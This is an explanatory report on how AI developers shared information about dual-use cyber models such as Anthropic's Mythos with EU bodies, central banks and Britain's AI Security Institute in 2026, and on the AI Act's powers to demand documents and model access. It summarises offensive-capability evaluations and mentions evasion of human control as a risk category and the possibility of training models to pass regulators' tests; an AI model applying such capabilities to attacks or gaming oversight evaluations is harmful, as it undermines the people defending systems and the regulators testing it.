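# Sharing Information About Dual-Use AI Capabilities with Foreign Regulators and International Bodies

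## What is capability information, and who asks developers for it?

A dual-use AI model has abilities that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Software security is the clearest example, because a model that finds flaws in a program can help its maintainers repair them or help an intruder break in. The model's developer usually learns of such an ability first, through its own tests. The banks, power companies and ministries that run the flawed software may be in other countries, and in 2026 several public authorities responsible for them asked developers what their models could do. How much developers should tell these authorities is contested, because information that helps a defender may also help an attacker or a competitor.

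"Dual-use" also has a narrower meaning. US federal regulations have applied the term to items with both commercial and military uses, while other writers apply it to any technology that can do good or harm, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American reporting system. The wider sense suits AI models, because criminals as well as armies could misuse them. The proposal based its own definition on a 2023 US executive order, since repealed, which referred to "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security" and gave as examples help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions too vague. A company that cannot tell what counts may report far too much, or nothing. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's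 central bank, used a simpler description, "a double-edged sword", according to Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026).

Capability information is any information about what a model can do, from a one-line summary to test methods and specific findings. Model access is permission to use or inspect the model itself, and an authority can have capability information without it. In April 2026 Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said that her staff had not yet been able to test Anthropic's new model but had learned something of how it works by talking to its developers (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026).

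### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests and safety assessment, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding software flaws and designing ways to exploit them.

Selected organisations could still use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a programme of defensive security work with eleven launch partners: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), four hardware makers (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also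 got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reported that European authorities were not among those first admitted. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model. In October, Anthropic began moving the members into a broader scheme with three tiers of access.

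### Six levels of detail

What a developer can hand over runs roughly from harmless to dangerous:

1. A summary of the model's abilities, with the risks the developer sees, its safeguards and its timetable.
2. Test scores.
3. Test methods and elicitation methods. An elicitation method is a technique for drawing out a model's strongest performance on a dangerous task.
4. Specific findings, such as a flaw in a named program that nobody has yet repaired.
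5. Use of the model.
6. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

High-level disclosure means a summary that leaves out methods or findings that would help someone cause harm. Detailed disclosure means full test results, methods, specific findings or technical design. Model access includes both using the model and possessing its weights.

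The ranking is rough. One unrepaired flaw in a popular operating system could do more damage in a week than a month of supervised use of the model, though fixing the flaw removes most of the danger. Technical design also fits the ranking poorly, because sharing it raises commercial concerns as much as safety ones. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that developers report all their dual-use tests and results, their safeguards and their computing power, but not the model's architecture, training data or training techniques.

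For Mythos Preview, the summary has been on Anthropic's website since 7 April, where any central bank could read it. Anthropic wrote that models like it can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

### What a published score reveals

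The most useful public scores are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One of the institute's two types of test was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

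The other sort, a cyber range, is a simulated network where the model must chain many steps together. The institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part, so the failure shows little about how it would handle the industrial part.

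A regulator can learn from this that the model, given a foothold inside a small, weakly defended network, can sometimes complete an attack by itself, and does so better than its predecessor. But the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, which is presumably what the supervisor of a large bank most wants to know.

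The score also depends on the test conditions and the model version, which a headline leaves out. Each attempt on a range was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. The AI Security Institute's May 2026 follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, released under the same name, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of a public dispute to this difference between versions. Some people who judged Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early version, which did perform close to GPT-5.5's level.

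Anthropic's own figures need the same care. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. But according to the system card, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, both since repaired, and the test left out some of the browser's normal protections. On another benchmark, Cybench, the model solved every challenge it attempted, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark is no longer very informative about the strongest models.

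### Methods, findings, use and weights

A recipient needs the methods to judge how far a score depends on the token budget, the version or the instructions. Methods are harder to share because a technique that lets a regulator reproduce a strong result also lets anyone else with a capable model do so. Not every method is sensitive, however. Carlini and colleagues published an outline of the simple set-up they used to make the model search for flaws. Anthropic attributed a jump in the model's general abilities to particular advances by human researchers. It declined to describe those advances publicly but gave external reviewers additional detail, and it conceded that this was the part of its evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

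Specific findings were the most closely guarded part of the April announcement. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues described many of them only in general terms and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes, digital fingerprints that will let readers confirm that the withheld documents existed in April, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They could still give aggregate figures that indicate how reliable the findings are without revealing where to attack. For example, security contractors who checked 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

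Users with access to a model may still be restricted in what they can do with it. Anthropic monitors Glasswing partners for misuse but does not block their requests, so that defenders can work without interruption. In models for general release, it plans to block prohibited uses and most of the riskier ones. An authority that tested a general-release model with those blocks in place would be measuring the blocks as much as the model. Unauthorised users can also gain access. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office, cites a Reuters report of 22 April that some had reached the model through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it had revoked their access.

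Once someone has a copy of a model's weights, nobody can revoke it. Glasswing participants use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they receive the model's answers but not a copy of the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* identifies publication and theft of the weights as the two routes to uncontrolled use. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so everyone can already use those models, and the developers can withhold only their methods, findings and technical designs.

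### Who receives the information

The home government is the government of the country where the developer is based, such as the United States for Anthropic. It has national security reasons to ask for capability information, and its agencies may want to use the model themselves. These agencies are separate recipients. Anthropic told Defense One (2026) that it had briefed senior US officials, including some at CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April cited a source who said the National Security Agency had Anthropic's Mythos model, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April, CISA did not. By July CISA was using Mythos to scan federal code, according to *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026), which cited Reuters.

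A foreign regulator is a public authority outside the developer's home country with legal duties that the model affects. Some regulate AI itself. For example, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It has to judge whether a developer has assessed and reduced risks as the law requires, so it needs to know about a model's safeguards and the quality of its testing as well as its capabilities.

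A sector supervisor, such as a central bank overseeing banks, has no authority over the model, but it can press the firms it oversees to prepare. Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reported that in April the German Banking Association was already consulting its members' security experts, the finance ministry and other authorities about Mythos. A cybersecurity agency, such as the BSI or the EU's ENISA, warns organisations and helps them repair their systems. A summary is enough for a general warning, but whoever fixes a particular product has to know what is wrong with it.

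AI security institutes test models for governments, so they want to use the models as well as read about them. What they learn also makes them a source of information for others. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the pace of AI progress to help governments prepare, and works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre, which turns such knowledge into advice for businesses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to monitor the financial system, so whatever a developer tells it may reach many governments. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Evaluation*, a second-hand news brief, reported that Anthropic had scheduled a briefing for the board.

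### Four questions in one

Whether developers should share capability information depends on who receives it and how much they receive. A person can consistently favour giving every central bank a summary, letting a few institutes with a record of testing use the model, and giving details of an unfixed flaw only to those who can fix it.

One briefing per model is probably too few. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues for telling defenders as early as possible, so that they have the most time to act before the news is public. But early information describes an unfinished model, as the institute's two sets of results show, and late information goes out of date. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and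 it has since released models that it describes as its strongest yet in cybersecurity.

Developers also have some legal duties to report. The 2023 executive order required them to report certain test results to the US government until its repeal. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an outline by the law firm CMS. But an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and a supervisor wants to hear about a new ability before then. EU law goes further, but the Commission could not fine developers of the most capable models until 2 August 2026.

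Developers have also made their own promises to share information, apart from what the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer's promise about what it would do if a model posed a serious public risk that the company had not reduced. The company would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", and this "may include" test results and plans for reducing the risk. The graders gave the promise 50%, objecting to the "may" and the "aim to". The promise also doesn't specify whether "appropriate" authorities could include foreign ones.

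## What did foreign governments ask for in 2026, and what did they receive?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, foreign authorities wanted the company to explain what the model could do and to let them use it. The European Commission got its first explanation about a week later, but access took much longer. Eurozone banks still had none in July, and the Commission did not confirm until September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a Mythos model. The Commission had no power to enforce a request before 2 August, so every briefing and offer until then was voluntary.

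### Briefings in April and May

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had talked to Mythos's developers by 11 April. Of the eight European cybersecurity authorities Politico asked, only the BSI had had any contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*.

The Commission met Anthropic on 15 April. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that Mythos carried risks and that the EU needed information about them. "We have received certain information," he added, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, which drew on AFP and Reuters reports. Regnier based the talks on Anthropic's commitment to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and linked to the AI Act. He said this commitment obliged the company to assess and reduce risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe". Anthropic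 was not offering Mythos to the European public, so his argument depended on the words "may or may not". A duty to assess risks does not require a company to let officials try its model, and at this stage Regnier was asking for an explanation.

By 4 May the explanation had become more technical. Reuters reporters Brice and Strupczewski quoted Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, as saying that Anthropic had given Commission representatives "technical details around cyber capabilities and the risk". The Commission was now assessing what these meant for EU policy and law. Anthropic had already published a summary and many of its own test figures, so the briefing presumably went further, but it is unclear how much. "Technical details" could mean anything from a walk through the published scores to an account of the test methods.

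The European Parliament received less. Its internal market committee held a hearing on 6 May, and Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, attended and confirmed that her office had held discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access. She said that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities, and that the jump in cyber skills was linked to improvement in the model's other abilities, so she expected other models to develop similar capabilities. Her staff reached these conclusions without using Mythos, which suggests that regulators can learn something about a model from published material and conversation.

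On 28 May Regnier said that Anthropic had given the EU "extensive information" on the risks Mythos could pose. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story that quoted him, also reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco that day to learn more about the model's capabilities.

### OpenAI offers its own model

In the meantime, OpenAI had begun a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, which it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Four days later it said that the EU could use the model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads the company's dealings with governments, made the offer in a letter to the Commission, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026).

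Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* that OpenAI planned to give the AI Office both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities could also use the cyber model for their own defence. Schaefer reported that the plan included security briefings with OpenAI's engineers. Osborne said that OpenAI had also started contacting individual member states to make sure that Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure "are properly defended".

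OpenAI had commercial reasons too. LaCasse said Anthropic's competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives while EU access to Mythos was in doubt. But the offer was substantial, because GPT-5.5 had performed close to the early version of Mythos Preview in tests. The Commission could learn a good deal from it about this class of model, though not how Mythos itself behaved or whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

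Regnier welcomed the offer at a press briefing on 11 May. He said OpenAI was "proactively offering to give access", while the Commission had "good exchanges" with Anthropic but could not yet speculate about access (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*). By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times.

Reporters disagreed about whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access by that point. Tolomia reported Regnier as saying at the briefing that the two sides had not yet begun to discuss it. Schaefer reported him as saying at the same briefing that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access, without success. Regnier's quoted words fit either version. If Tolomia is right, Anthropic had not refused the Commission in those first five weeks, because the Commission had not asked. By the end of the month the Commission was clearly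 seeking access, because the officials travelling to San Francisco planned to ask for the model.

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, that since early May it had worked with "EU and national cyber agencies", private companies and infrastructure operators to equip them with its most advanced cyber models. It did not name the agencies or give any terms.

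### From an offer to actual use

The people who told Bloomberg about the San Francisco trip also said any final decision to let the EU use Mythos would probably need US government approval. The White House had recently rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations, citing security concerns. Anthropic described the visit as part of its continuing engagement with "the EU, allied democracies and international institutions". Another person said the company was working urgently to expand access in Europe.

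The meeting took place on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The next day Anthropic announced a wider expansion of Glasswing, which it said followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners including the US government.

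Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after the EU asked for the model, but ENISA did not yet have working access. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, quotes a source close to the talks as saying that the priority was to agree terms and build "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access". Regnier welcomed the offer but stressed that Mythos was not a one-off and that the Commission needed a clear picture of the risks.

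On 12 June a US government directive interrupted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. On 1 July the Commission said that it would intensify its discussions with Anthropic and that the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

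Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic at a hearing on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the substitution annoyed members. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people safe in Europe as well as in the United States, and to stop the model from becoming a geopolitical weapon. Greenberg cited Glasswing, whose members had found more than 10,000 flaws, and warned that competitors would have similar models within months. Anthropic had already published all of this on 2 June. A technical witness could in principle have told the committee more than a policy chief would, but a public hearing is a poor place to describe a dangerous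 model in detail.

Meanwhile, officials had been reminding Anthropic of the Commission's coming powers. In May, Regnier said that once enforcement began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory. Thirty members of Parliament from six political groups had written to Virkkunen in May, calling for ENISA to get access.

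On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic had released to approved partners in June. He credited the access to "our constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that the Commission has not said whether the political pressure made a difference. Regnier's wording suggests that the access was negotiated rather than obtained through the new powers.

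ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Next Web counted five months from the April announcement, and contrasted this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available and a company gives up less by sharing a model it is releasing anyway. But ENISA had also received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

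The delay had more than one cause. The American restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations even after they ended. Techzine also cited a Bloomberg account of months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. European security arrangements also took time. The Commission is building a secure testing platform with its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, but did not plan to finish it until the end of 2026. ENISA started without the platform, so access evidently did not depend on its completion.

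Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos only for defensive work such as testing software, not for checking whether the company has assessed the model's risks properly. That check is a job for a regulator, and the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act. The September announcement did not mention the AI Office. ENISA's findings can still reach the Commission, since the agency supports the department responsible for digital policy.

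### What central banks and financial supervisors wanted

Central bankers instead wanted banks to have the model. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, said at a conference in Rome that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). This is partly an argument about business, because if American banks can scan their systems with Mythos and German banks cannot, the American banks gain an advantage even if no bank is attacked.

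A week later, Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, made the security argument, telling Reuters that European banks needed Mythos to protect themselves against attacks by models of this kind. Evidently thinking that the decision might not be Anthropic's alone, he urged EU authorities to request it from Anthropic or from the Trump administration (Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026)).

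Euro-area finance ministers discussed access to Mythos on 4 May. They reached no agreement, though Anthropic had privately indicated to officials that Europeans would get access "soon", according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the ministers' group, said afterwards that Europe had to include Washington in the conversation, the Miami Herald reported.

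The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, focused on what banks could do without the model. It held calls with banks' chief risk officers and collected information on their preparations. In an interview reported on 13 May, Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervision arm, said, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). On 25 June, Buch (2026), the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, replied by letter to a European Parliament member's question about AI risks. The letter lists an industry event in May, a crisis scenario for banks to test themselves against, and support for international work on AI rules, but does not mention any request to Anthropic.

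In July the ECB gave eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats. It told them to protect internet-facing systems first, repair flaws faster and replace ageing technology. Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that limits on access to models like Mythos still excluded these banks. A bank can follow this advice without Mythos, and a supervisor can write it from a public summary, but a bank can't learn from it which of its own programs have flaws. In May, large American banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that the model had found in their systems.

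Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, thought the gap was less serious than others did. He told the 6 May hearing that companies were already fixing flaws successfully with less sophisticated models, and he expected a painful few years but not a "doomsday".

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, would class the "uncontrolled and immediate availability" of models like Mythos as a systemic risk, its spokesperson said, according to Bloomberg's *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk*. Bloomberg presented this as a warning against giving banks quick and easy access, which would put FINMA at odds with the Bundesbank. But the danger FINMA described was that almost all existing software could suddenly prove to have unknown flaws, which attackers would exploit at once using AI. That danger would come from giving everyone the model, not from letting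 a supervised bank scan its own code under Anthropic's monitoring. FINMA's objection to uncontrolled release is therefore closer than it seems to the position of the Bundesbank, which was asking for controlled access, and Nagel also wanted to prevent misuse.

### Britain and countries outside Europe

Britain was able to use Mythos Preview months before the EU. Its AI Security Institute tested the model and published the results, so other governments could read an assessment that did not come from the developer. The institute had been testing models' cyber abilities since 2023. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that this record may explain why Britain was preferred. He suggested that Anthropic may have wanted excellent testers with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy, and that the EU's AI Office was still "an unknown quantity".

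Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. But Politico had reported in April that some of the office's officials thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to handle a major crisis. Law's explanation is plausible, though it is an outsider's guess at Anthropic's motives.

A tester with access to several companies' models can also produce information that no single developer has. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

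British banks also seemed set to get Mythos before others. PYMNTS cited a 15 April report that Anthropic was ready to begin offering it to them. Almost three weeks later, Brice and Strupczewski wrote that no European bank had it yet.

Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said in April that he wanted to raise Mythos with his counterparts because they shared an interest in the resilience of the financial system. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, was also monitoring the model. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, asked Anthropic to discuss the model's capabilities with the board's members, according to FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks*.

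Companies in some of these countries got the model in June. Glasswing's new members included organisations in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries, according to a Financial Times list in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* listed NATO and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among them. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people each. This access can make a country safer without its government learning much about the model. Samsung can use Mythos to repair its products, for example, but South Korea's authorities learn about the model only if Samsung or Anthropic tells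 them.

The table sets the main requests beside the answers.

| Who asked | For what | When (2026) | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, Germany | Explanation | By 11 April | Talks with the developers, no testing at that point |
| European Commission | Information on risks and capabilities | From 15 April | Four or five meetings by 11 May, including a technical briefing |
| Bundesbank and euro-area finance ministers | Use of Mythos by European banks | April and May | Eurozone banks still excluded in July |
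| European Parliament committee | Public answers from Anthropic | 6 May and 14 July | Anthropic declined the first date and sent a technical employee to the second |
| European Commission | Use of Mythos by the EU | Late May | Offer to ENISA around 1 June, testing of Mythos 5 confirmed on 10 September |
| Nobody: OpenAI made the offer | Use of GPT-5.5-Cyber by EU bodies and others | 11 May | ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra |
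| AI Security Institute, UK | Use for testing | Spring | Use of Mythos Preview, with published results |

### Were European regulators "shut out"?

Schaefer's headline in May was that Anthropic had shut the EU out of its most advanced cyber model, Mythos. This was accurate about access, and remained so for the EU's own agencies until ENISA could use the model. But it was wrong to suggest that the Commission and the BSI didn't know about Mythos. Anthropic had briefed both within about a week of the announcement, and Schaefer mentions the four or five meetings in the article.

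The charge applies better to other authorities. Seven of the eight cybersecurity agencies in Politico's survey had heard nothing from Anthropic directly. They could read what the company had published but could not ask it questions. Parliament waited until July, and most of what it then heard had already been published.

The Commission's briefings are harder to judge because neither side has described them in detail. The best evidence is that the Commission spoke of "extensive information" but still sent people to California to learn more. A regulator that has only been briefed relies on the developer's account of the model and cannot run tests the developer did not think of. So the Commission had good reason to complain about access even if Anthropic answered all its questions.

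"Shut out" also suggests that Anthropic singled out Europe. There is some support for this, as AFP reported that none of the 40 or so companies first offered access was from outside the United States. But Britain's institute had the model, and in April the American agency CISA did not. Washington was also resisting wider distribution. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, objected to American power, a complaint Anthropic could not have resolved by being more forthcoming. She told Schaefer that if the US government was limiting access, Europe could not claim strategic autonomy while Washington decided "which AI models we are allowed to see".

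European officials spent most of their effort on one company. The German Marshall Fund's July analysis, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, cites reports that the most capable Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, the more restricted version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public. If those reports are right, a supervisor briefed only by Anthropic and OpenAI would miss part of the threat.

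ENISA got access in September but still had less than the most favoured users. Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and a Commission spokesperson told Techzine that ENISA did not have it. According to an insider, Britain's AI Security Institute did not have it either.

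## What can the European Commission legally demand?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, answers and access to models from the developers of general-purpose AI, and to fine those that refuse. The developers' duties under the AI Act began a year earlier, but until August the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares (2026) pointed out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. These powers took effect on schedule, although EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act this year. The rules on high-risk AI systems, for example, now start in December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

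Developers have until August 2027 to bring into compliance models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to work out which of their models qualify for this deadline. Mythos Preview is too recent to qualify.

Only the Commission holds these powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. It can use them to check that a developer is following the Act and to investigate the most serious risks. A national authority that enforces the Act may ask the Commission to step in, but a central bank that wants to warn its banks has no right of its own. In April, the Bundesbank wanted eurozone banks to get a tool for scanning their software, but the Commission could not have used these powers to get it for them. Anthropic and the EU would still have to negotiate access today.

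### Which models face the strictest rules

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises.

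Article 51 of the Act puts a model in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed test for that, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

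The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria include benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of users. This power matters for dual-use capabilities because training compute is only a rough guide to how well a model can break into a network. A smaller model that was unusually good at this would be covered only if the Commission noticed and designated it.

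### Documents and answers

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must keep, and developers have to produce it when the AI Office asks. Under an annex to the Act, it covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, and the computing power used. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must add a detailed description of its evaluation strategies and results, and of any adversarial testing. The American proposal *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would have let developers keep much of this information to themselves.

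The Commission may also request "any additional information" that it needs to assess whether the developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

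The Commission's power to demand information is broad, but the information must be necessary. For example, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unrepaired flaws by April. The Commission would probably struggle to justify demanding the full list, because it can judge whether Anthropic tested its model properly without knowing which part of which browser is vulnerable. It could more easily justify asking for a few examples to check that the model's findings were real. The Act does not address this point directly.

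### Access to the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so if the developer's documents and answers do not establish whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can request access to the model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model, or through other technical means "including source code".

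The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it, in addition to the API and the source code. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The access can include everything that the developer's own employees have and is not limited to that, whereas ENISA negotiated much less access for Mythos 5.

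The Commission would still need a reason to demand weights. The access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission must specify the means, components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. It could measure hacking skill without the weights, by giving the model tasks. Weights would be more useful for finding out whether a little retraining removes the model's safeguards, which testers can't fully establish from outside. The regulation doesn't say that a copy must leave the developer's premises, so Commission staff could in principle work with the weights on the developer's own machines.

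Developers must remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission could therefore presumably require a version of the model without the blocks on risky requests found in general releases. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

The most unusual provision lets the Commission require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is probably meant to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that could read them would learn what the regulator was looking for and could train its next model to pass. But developers also use logs to detect stolen accounts and misuse. With logging off, the Commission would have to detect any intruder in its account without the developer's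 help.

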